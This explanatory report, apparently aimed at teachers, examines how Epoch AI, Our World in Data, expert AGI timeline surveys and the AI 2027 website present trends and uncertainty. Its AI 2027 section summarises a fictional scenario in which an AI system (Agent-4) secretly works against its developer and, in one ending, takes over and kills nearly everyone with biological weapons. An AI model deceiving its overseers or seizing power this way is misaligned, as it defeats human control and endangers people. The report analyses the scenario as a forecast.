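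Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The slopes are 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. Because the scale is arbitrary, comparing the slopes is more informative than looking at either one alone.

The size of the speed-up depends on the date chosen for the break between the old trend and the new one. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went back to 2021, put the break in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, and found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and testing it on later data. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall, on the ECI, on METR's time horizons and on an index of mathematics tests. Several smoothly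 accelerating curves did nearly as well, and the staff concluded that they could not determine a precise rate.

A single straight line best fit the data on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data include only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The rate of "14 points a year" may therefore not apply to AI in general.

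Fitting the line only to record-setters also means that a period without records can't lower it until the next record arrives. For example, Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the extended line had reached 164.5. In the April 2026 report, Epoch AI also tried assigning each day the best score so far, which does count periods without records, and still found the acceleration.

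Each new result can also shift every model's score slightly, because Epoch AI refits the whole index together. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier analysis, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of the scores. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would inflate their ECI, and a specialised model can score poorly despite being excellent in its own field.

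### How the page has presented uncertainty

Epoch AI launched the original *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard in April 2023. Its announcement highlighted the confidence intervals, uncertainty labels and links to research papers, which Epoch AI said would help readers see "how much you should trust our findings". In June 2024, the dashboard's headline figures were still ranges. Training compute was growing "4-5x per year", costs were growing 2 to 3 times a year, and better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months.

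The December 2025 version gave a single headline figure for each trend, with a confidence label and a 90% interval. For the ECI, Epoch AI gave 15.5 points a year, with an interval of 13 to 18 and the label "Confident". It gave the growth in Nvidia's total computing power the less certain label "Likely". The database uses the same two words for individual models, where "confident" means within a factor of 3. The words must mean something else for trends, because a factor of 3 either way would put a growth rate of 5 anywhere between 1.7 and 15, which is too wide a range to call "confident".

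The text of the November 2026 cards gives central figures, though the interactive charts may add ranges when a visitor hovers over them. Ranges are available elsewhere on the site. A plain-text summary by Epoch AI gives the range of 4 to 6 for training compute. The analysis behind the ECI card has a shaded band that shows where the next record-setting model should fall, from 166 to 176 points for one released on 1 January 2027. These analyses are probably better than the cards for showing students how uncertain a number is.

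The page's explanation of progress has also changed. According to the original announcement, better algorithms and more training compute had improved performance by comparable amounts. The December 2025 page still had a card for algorithmic progress. The November 2026 version has no such card, and according to its introduction, "the story is dominated by scale". A reader who starts there could easily conclude that nearly all progress comes from more chips.

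### "Set to continue through 2030"

The page says its trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030", but the research behind that sentence is more conditional. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined what could stop training runs from growing about 4 times a year. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that electric power would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* went further and argued that growth would likely continue. The most credible reasons it gave for a change were investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates a large part of research and development.

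The 2024 research also supports a slower rate than the one on the card. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, growth of 4 times a year reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP after six years. Growth of 5 times a year would reach 8 × 10²⁹, about four times the size Epoch AI had judged likely to be possible.

Other figures on the site suggest that chip supply could limit the growth of training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run eventually needs a share of the world's chips that doubles every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on the subject, so that share can grow at most three- to fivefold. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. With capital spending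 already near $1 trillion a year, this would take what it called "dramatic economic changes".

Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers miss the progress made while they wait, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, which is also slower than the growth in training compute.

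Even a feasible training run may not be worth the money. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that companies experiment to find better training recipes before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

Growth until 2030 is still possible. The next two years are easier to predict than the following two, since a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build and Epoch AI can follow construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A single sentence about "these trends" combines such plans with guesses about chip factories and investors in 2030.

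### Projecting the number of large models

Epoch AI's model-count tool, from May 2025, presents the future quite differently. It projects how many notable models will have used more than a chosen amount of training compute, a question that matters for laws such as the EU AI Act, which sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimates how many models will appear each year and how their compute will compare with the largest, and draws simulated models from that distribution. Visitors see three scenarios:

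| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models that year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

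In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending because progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The median scenario continues past trends, with training compute growing 4.6-fold a year, but it also depends on judgment. A first version implied unreasonably high electricity demand in 2030, so the staff lowered spending in the median and aggressive scenarios. They also compared their assumptions with forecasts from 13 colleagues.

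Each scenario has an 80% band that covers uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. The bands are easy to misread because they take each scenario's spending and model numbers as given, so the band around the median is narrower than an overall 80% forecast would be. Epoch AI assigns no probability to the scenarios themselves and calls the outer two "plausible extremes". Visitors can still see that the answer varies almost ninefold by 2030 and which assumptions cause the variation, neither of which is shown in the trends page's sentence about 2030.

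### Data Insights as short lessons

Most of the analyses behind the cards come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short pieces that each present one finding. The title states the result, as in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". Each piece has a chart and a short summary, and the fuller ones also have a data table, the method and a section on limitations. This format suits a single lesson because a student can download the data points, refit the line and check whether the result still holds with a different start date.

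Readers need to take the same care with the titles as with the cards. One from October 2026 reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers is "doubling roughly every month". That rate describes a recent burst. Doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase, which nobody at Epoch AI predicts.

For its review of 2025, Epoch AI retold its most popular insights under two headings, "In short" and "Why this matters". The second section often uses a measurement to make a forecast. For example, one insight measured how far open models that run on a personal computer lag behind the best models. Under "Why this matters", Epoch AI wrote that any new capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That follows only if the lag stays the same and developers keep releasing open models that run on a personal computer. Finding those two assumptions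 would be a useful class exercise.

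## Our World in Data: AI compute charts and the article on expert timelines

Our World in Data's chart of training compute, adapted from Epoch AI's database, shows amounts that have a true value, although outsiders can sometimes only estimate it. Its article on AI timelines reports experts' guesses about something that has not happened, so readers need a different warning for the article than for the chart.

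### How the compute chart's warnings changed

The site keeps dated copies of its charts, and four of them show the warning about uncertainty becoming more specific.

| Archived copy | Unit | What the colours show | Warning about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | PetaFLOP | Domain, such as language or vision | "Some uncertainty" |
| 17 April 2026 | PetaFLOP | Domain | "Some uncertainty" |
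| 27 November 2026 | FLOP | Reported or estimated | Epoch AI estimated some of the values |
| 2 December 2026 | FLOP | Reported or estimated | The same, with Epoch AI's 90% bounds below the chart |

In April 2026, Our World in Data described the figures as "estimated from AI literature, albeit with some uncertainty". Epoch AI's "speculative" figures may be 31 times too high or too low, but a reader could take "some uncertainty" to mean a few percent. The notes below the chart explained why training takes so much computation, but not how the figures were estimated.

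At that time the site had separate charts for compute and training data. The training data chart, Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), was still up on 19 August. By late November the site had merged the two into one chart, with one menu for choosing the quantity and another for the colours.

The new colours show whether a model's compute figure was reported by its developer or estimated. Our World in Data counts a figure as reported if "Reported" is among the methods Epoch AI lists for it. It counts every other figure as estimated, including the few for which Epoch AI has not recorded a method.

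The "estimated" colour therefore covers figures of very different quality. Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, training took about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI would label that estimate "confident". It would use "likely" if the chip count came from an engineer on a podcast, and "speculative" if it had inferred the compute from models with similar abilities. The chart would show all three in the same colour, so a student who trusts only reported figures would also reject some good estimates.

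The view is still a clear improvement, especially for the largest models. Developers rarely announce how much compute those models used, so most of the highest points on the chart should be coloured as "estimated", which the domain view would not show.

The bounds are harder to use because they are in the notes, and the two colours don't show which bound applies to which point. Epoch AI at least puts a question mark beside speculative models on its own graph. Error bars would be more informative, but if each factor of ten took up two centimetres of the axis, the bar for a speculative model would be six centimetres tall. Hundreds of these bars would overlap and be unreadable, though a chart of ten selected models could include error bars.

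The date under the chart is also misleading. In the December copy, it is "Last updated March 12, 2025", but the site retrieved the data on 26 November 2026. A student who cites the March date will make the data look 20 months older than they are.

### Downloads, embeds and screenshots

The notes below the chart let a student trace a number to its source. They name Epoch AI as the provider, give the retrieval date, explain the sorting rule and link to the site's code. The data can be downloaded as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program, or loaded into Google Sheets with one formula, so a class can refit a trend without programming. Teachers may reuse the charts without asking permission if they cite the site, according to Our World in Data's *Frequently asked questions*. They can also edit the slides available for selected topics, according to Our World in Data's *Teaching with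 OWID*.

A teacher who puts the interactive chart on a course page must choose between a live version and an archived one. The live version receives new data, and its design can change. For example, a worksheet written in April might give GPT-4's compute as 21 billion petaFLOP, while a student using the live chart in December would find 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The archived version never changes, so it is safer for exercises with an answer key. Our World in Data recommends archived copies for academic publications because authors can cite them by date and address.

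An image of the chart loses much more than an interactive embed, which has a link at the bottom to the full notes. The image keeps the title and credit line but leaves out the bounds, the definitions and the sorting rule. Readers also can't select a point to read its value or change the colours, so an image of the domain view doesn't show which figures are estimates. A teacher who needs a still image can reduce the loss by choosing the reported-or-estimated view and copying the three bounds into the caption.

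### The argument of "Scaling up"

Veronika Samborska interprets these charts in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). For most of the field's history, she writes, many researchers expected that capable AI would need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. She argues that much of the recent improvement came instead from making existing kinds of system larger. Her evidence is a chart for each of three inputs:

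| Input | Doubling time since 2010 | Largest value she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 9 to 10 months | Almost 13 trillion tokens (GPT-4) |
| Parameters | About 1 year | 1.6 trillion (QMoE) |
| Training compute | About 6 months | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The data and parameter charts start in 1950 with Theseus, a robotic mouse built by the mathematician Claude Shannon, which learned its way through a maze from 40 data points. To make the recent numbers easier to picture, Samborska notes that GPT-4's training text was over 2,000 times as long as the English Wikipedia, and that a high-end graphics card would need about 45,000 years to do the computation for the largest model.

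Between 1950 and 2010, compute doubled about every two years. Since then, it has grown about fourfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rate for all notable models but slower than its rate for frontier language models.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of data, so growth in parameters and data produces growth in compute, and the three trends are not independent evidence. If parameters double every 12 months and data every 9.5, their product doubles every 5.3 months, close to the rate Samborska gives for compute. The match is only approximate because each chart includes different models.

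The three charts show that the inputs grew enormously, but none of them measures capability. The claim that larger systems perform better depends on a few examples and on studies cited in the endnotes. The charts also can't show how much of the progress came from better algorithms. In 2023, Epoch AI credited algorithms with about as much of the progress as compute.

Samborska is less careful with one disputed point. She writes that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size, and that such jumps are concerning because they make harmful behaviour harder to anticipate. Readers who skip the endnotes will think the jumps are established, because she mentions only in an endnote that some researchers attribute them to how tests are scored. If a four-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right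 half the time scores 6%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 66%. Steady improvement on digits would then look like a sudden new ability.

She also says without qualification that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, although OpenAI never disclosed the number. The article has become outdated because the site updates its data more often than its text. A copy from July 2026 still gave 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the largest training run, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was by then a year old.

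### The forecasts of 1,128 people

In Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), Max Roser, the site's founder, asks when experts expect AI to match human abilities. His first chart shows how 356 researchers answered a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted in summer 2022. Each vertical line marks the date by which one researcher saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Half of the lines are before 2061, and 90% fall within a hundred years. Some researchers thought AI would never reach human level.

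A larger graphic adds two earlier surveys, the forecasting website Metaculus and a study by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The sources did not all ask about the same thing:

| Source | When | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–2020 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker |
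| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical person |
| Metaculus | November 2022 | Meet the site's own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Cotra | 2020, updated 2022 | Change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

The total of 1,128 consists of 812 surveyed experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. Only the surveyed experts have individual lines. The Metaculus forecasters appear as a combined forecast of an even chance by 2040, so the graphic doesn't show how much they disagreed.

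To make her forecast, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then used several hypotheses about learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train an equally capable system with 2020's methods. One hypothesis was based on all the computation a brain performs up to about age 32. She then extrapolated past trends to find when someone could afford that much compute. Her median was 2050, and the medians of her most aggressive and most conservative plausible scenarios were 2040 and 2090. Two years later she moved her central date earlier, to 2040.

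Roser concludes that experts have no consensus about when human-level AI will arrive, and that individual experts are very unsure of their own dates. He also concludes that most of them still see an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years, a prospect he thinks public debate has hardly begun to take seriously.

The graphic supports the first conclusion well, because a reader sees hundreds of opinions spread over a century. It shows less about each expert's own uncertainty, because each line marks only the 50% date. In the 2019 survey, the average expert gave a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2105. Roser mentions this 70-year range only in an endnote. In the main text, he also warns that experts in a technology often forecast it badly. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but they flew two years later.

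The second conclusion depends more on the wording of the question. In the 2016 edition of the Grace survey, researchers who were asked when machines could do every task gave an average date of 2061. A smaller group who were asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2138. Roser reports this 77-year gap in a box at the end, but the graphic uses only the answers about tasks. If it had used the answers about occupations, a transformation within 50 years would have looked much less like the majority view.

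When the World Economic Forum republished the article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023), the summary above it left out some of the detail. The summary still mentions the disagreement among experts, but it describes the 90% who had given a date for an even chance as 90% who "believe it's plausible".

### What the article leaves out by now

Roser mentioned future updates, but a copy of the article from November 2025 still described the 2022 survey as the most recent. A year later, Our World in Data still featured the article on its AI page, with the original date of February 2023. The article is best read as a record of opinion from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

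The largest change came in the next edition of the same survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, as reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. For every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. (Roser's 2061 is the median of individual researchers' dates, while the survey team's 2060 comes from averaging their probability curves.)

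Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, also used the 2023 survey for researchers' dates. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. Only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part in 2023. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

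By autumn 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, ten years earlier than in Roser's graphic. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advises caution because the Metaculus definition requires robotic skills but not long independent work, and because the forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. The same selection probably affects AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reports a median of 2030 among people who chose to take its previous survey.

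A panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave much later dates in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

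The institute also worded the question indirectly, asking when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which allows it to score the answers later. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, describes a problem with an earlier question of this type. The institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone who believed the chance was 23% could correctly have answered 35%, by allowing for panellists who would misjudge the situation. The institute corrected its report.

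The near-term record suggests that experts' dates tend to be too late. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The 2026 panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These misses are a reason not to treat the panel's later date as a correction to Metaculus, though they don't show how wrong the same people are about 2050.

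### How the display changes the result

The 2023 survey's headline date also depends on how analysts combine and plot the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each researcher's three pairs, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, making several of these choices differently.

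The answers varied with the wording of the question even before anyone fitted a curve. The survey asked half the researchers for the year by which the chance would be 50%, and for every task their median answer was 20 years away. It asked the other half for the chance within 20 years, and their median answer was 30% rather than 50%.

The usual graph of the results hides most of the disagreement. It shows an average curve with a narrow band around it, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so with enough respondents it would be narrow even if they disagreed completely. For example, if individual probabilities for a given year had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the band around the average of 1,714 answers would extend only 1.7 points either way. Grace and colleagues explain that their band became thinner in 2023 because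 the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged, and they plot a random selection of individual curves beside it.

Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves instead. For 2048, the shaded area runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, with a quarter of the answers above it and a quarter below. He chose the middle half because shading 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole graph. A reader of the usual graph could easily believe that researchers nearly agree, but his makes their disagreement clear.

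He also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, treating them as versions of one question. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Answers included | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

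The change from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from including occupations, because his other changes barely affect the 50% date for either question alone. The 80% date, 2103, is earlier than both of the original dates, which combining the questions could not produce. It is earlier because he takes the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. If a quarter of researchers think full automation is almost impossible, the mean can't rise much above 75%, however certain everyone else is. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that quarter is. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 and 2103 show how far the dates move under another reasonable method and are not corrections of the published dates.

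Combining the questions is debatable too. Only the researchers who were asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon. He also gives both questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the tasks question. Weighting by the number of answers would move the combined date earlier.

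He favors a combined figure for the practical reason that readers otherwise choose one of the two dates. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. When there is room for just one sentence, he recommends giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single median.

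Students will probably find Roser's lines easier to understand than a shaded area of probability curves, because each line is one person's answer. Both displays mix real disagreement with the effects of wording, since different researchers answered different versions of the question. Colouring Roser's lines by the version each person received would show students how much of the spread comes from the wording.

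## The AI 2027 website: how a story, live charts and footnotes present a forecast

While Roser's graphic collects the dates predicted by hundreds of people, AI 2027 details one small team's forecast almost month by month. Its dated sections run from "Mid 2025" to October 2027 and then split into two endings.

### What a visitor sees

A panel of statistics on the right of the page changes as the visitor scrolls, and the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* recommends this feature to readers. When Kokotajlo posted half of the story on a forum, he urged people to read it on the website instead, partly for this "sliding dashboard" (AI Futures Project). The panel is live only in that it follows the reader's place in the story, showing numbers the authors chose in advance. Epoch AI's charts, by contrast, change when new data arrive.

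The plot follows OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, as it trains a series of AI systems called Agent-0 to Agent-5, most of which help build their successors. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3 can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March, and by September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower tells the press in October. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the visitor chooses the outcome. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

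The story has about a hundred numbered footnotes before the split, and the race ending has 33 more. Boxes that the reader can expand explain technical ideas or give the reasons for a date. Five research supplements, each on its own page, cover:

- compute;
- timelines, meaning when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding;
- takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves after that;
- the goals that AI systems might develop;
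- security against the theft of models.

Most of the explanations of uncertainty are in the boxes, footnotes and supplements, and a visitor can finish the story without opening any of them.

### Who made it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of the scenario and both endings. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style. The AI Futures Project says "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Alexander said in his blog's launch post that he could not take credit for the forecast.

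Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the website (AI Futures Project). Lightcone is a nonprofit that also runs the forum LessWrong. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* mentions work on a sequel to AI 2027.

The four content authors wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. The story also drew on feedback from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of advanced AI.

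### Tracing a number to its supplement

In the section for late 2025, a chart gives Agent-1's training compute as 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The number comes from the compute supplement by Dean, which lists the inputs:

| Input | Value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world while Agent-1 trains | Equal to 18 million H100s | Trends in chip production and efficiency |
| Share used by the leading company | 9% | Companies' spending plans and judgment |
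| Share of those chips used for training | 40% | A guess based on OpenAI's computing in 2024 |
| Training period | July 2025 to February 2026 | The story's timeline |

The first three inputs give the number of chips in use:

18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100s

Eight months is about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds. With the 30% utilization that Dean assumes for the company's yearly compute budget, the total is:

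650,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds × 0.30 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Dean labels each section of the supplement with a level of confidence. The sections on chip production and on who owns the chips are "uncertain but informed". The section on how a company divides its chips between uses, which supplies the 40%, is "a best guess not an informed forecast". Agent-1's figure depends on all three sections, so it is no more certain than the best guess, but its bar on the story page has no such label.

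The 40% may well have been the weakest input. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used 9.6% of its research compute, although they counted a narrower category than Dean did. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found growth in compute mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Even Grok 4, the largest known run, used only about an eighth of Agent-1's compute. Companies seem to have acquired roughly the chips Dean expected but used them differently, though they disclose too little to rule out a larger secret run.

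The story page and its supplement give different figures for OpenBrain's 2026 revenue. A card headed "Key metrics 2026", shown at the end of that year in the story, gives $35 billion, while Dean's table in the supplement gives $45 billion. Dean starts from OpenAI's actual revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, a rise of 300%, and assumes that growth slows to 250% in 2025 and 221% in 2026. When the authors scored the scenario, they quoted $55 billion, but that is annualized revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year and is therefore higher than the year's actual total at a fast-growing company. The $35 billion and $45 billion figures are both yearly totals, so annualizing doesn't explain the gap between them.

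The card also puts AI's worldwide power use at 38 gigawatts, while the supplement's table puts it at 29. Both put OpenBrain's computing costs at $40 billion. Anyone who cites one of these figures should say whether it came from the story or the supplement.

### Data, extrapolation and invention

The figures on the page range from estimates of real systems to details made up for the plot:

| Figure | Kind | What it is based on |
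|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate | Outside evidence about a real training run |
| OpenBrain's 2026 revenue, $35 billion | Extrapolation | OpenAI's recent growth, assumed to slow gradually |
| Agent-1's training compute, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Extrapolation and judgment | Chip trends and a guess about how the company uses its chips |
| Algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 | Judgment | The authors' view of how much AI helps researchers |
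| AI coding skill compared with human professionals | Judgment | The authors' ratings |
| OpenBrain's net public approval in July 2027, −35% | Invention | The plot |

The skill ratings in the panel must have been judgments from the start, though they are easy to mistake for test results. Soon after the launch, a reader objected that the panel already placed AI coding at the bottom of the professional range in mid-2025, although AI agents were still poor at long tasks. Dean, commenting under the username romeo, agreed and lowered the early ratings so that they stayed below the professional range until December 2025. He changed them because of this argument, not because of a new measurement. He also said that the ratings describe AI systems inside the company and that public models would reach the low end of the human range only in early to mid-2026, so readers could not check the panel directly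 against a public chatbot.

The page sometimes labels its figures by type. A chart of how OpenBrain divides its computing power labels the 2024 figures "estimate" and the 2027 figures "projection". A similar label beside each number in the panel would take up little space. The story's prose is harder to label because a single paragraph can mix different types of claim. The section for late 2026, for example, combines a projected 30% rise in the stock market with an invented protest by 10,000 people in Washington.

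Precise numbers add to the problem because they look equally exact whether the forecasts behind them are good or bad. The card shows AI using 2.5% of American power capacity, or 33 gigawatts out of 1.34 terawatts. The total capacity is a small extrapolation from a known quantity, but the 33 gigawatts depend on forecasts of how many chips companies will buy, how efficient those chips will be and how many will be in the United States.

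### How the site states its uncertainty

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy, but its foreword also calls the story "one of many possible futures". The two are compatible because even the best available guess about a long chain of events is very unlikely to be right in every detail. If a story has 20 independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance of all 20 happening is about 1%.

Lifland said in his AXRP interview that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They then filled in many details they knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals, which they found very hard to predict but made themselves specify. The text doesn't distinguish the main points from the details, so readers who haven't heard the interview have to guess which claims the team would defend.

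The authors have a reasonable case for being so specific. They argue that writing out a whole scenario reveals questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. A vague statement that AI "could advance rapidly" would have been safer but nearly impossible to score.

Two of the expandable boxes explain how uncertainty grows. According to the box at the end of 2026, the AI's progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than the story shows. In the story, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task in roughly a year, so the range runs from about ten weeks to five years. The October 2027 box compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

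The project's "About" page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" (AI Futures Project). Agent-4, the whistleblower and both endings all come later, so the authors have less confidence in the parts of the story that readers are most likely to remember.

The choice of endings can also mislead readers about how likely each one is. The authors first wrote the race ending, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's decision and wrote the slowdown ending, asking what would be most likely to keep humans in control from there (AI Futures Project). In a footnote to the original foreword, they say the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation (AI Futures Project). The authors therefore did not consider the two endings equally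 likely, but the page presents the choice without probabilities. A box before the choice warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, but gives little indication of how likely the authors think it is.

The foreword also gives readers reasons to trust the forecast. It cites Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard and a recommendation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who adds that "nobody has a crystal ball". It also cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which anticipated restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The foreword admits that this scenario got many things wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, the wave of AI propaganda it predicted never came, while the export restrictions and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived in 2022, two to three years earlier than predicted. The 2021 scenario is good evidence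 that Kokotajlo could forecast AI a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research, since nobody has a track record for that.

### A title earlier than the authors' medians

The date is the part of the forecast that most readers will remember, because it is in the title and the web address. At launch, the authors qualified it in the first footnote, where they wrote that they disagreed somewhat about timelines, that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "somewhat longer" than the story's, and that the story showed "something like our mode" (AI Futures Project). They referred readers to the timelines supplement for exact numbers.

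Readers would have learned much more from the numbers than from the word "somewhat". In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 (AI Futures Project). Alexander wrote in the launch post that he and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning AI had about a one in five chance of progressing at least that fast. A general reader can understand that without knowing what a mode is, but Alexander put it on his own blog rather than in the foreword.

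The team kept 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's mode and to avoid the trouble of changing it, but another passage in the launch post suggests the date also served a purpose. Alexander hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The foreword says the story is not an exhortation, and the authors say they hope the events never happen, but Alexander, at least, wanted it to change what readers considered possible.

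In November 2025, the authors added a note to the foreword that moved the warning about their medians from a footnote into the main text. They admit there that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built, and they link to their current forecasts, but they repeat the vague wording and still leave out the medians. Two months later, while correcting newspapers that had misreported its forecasts, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

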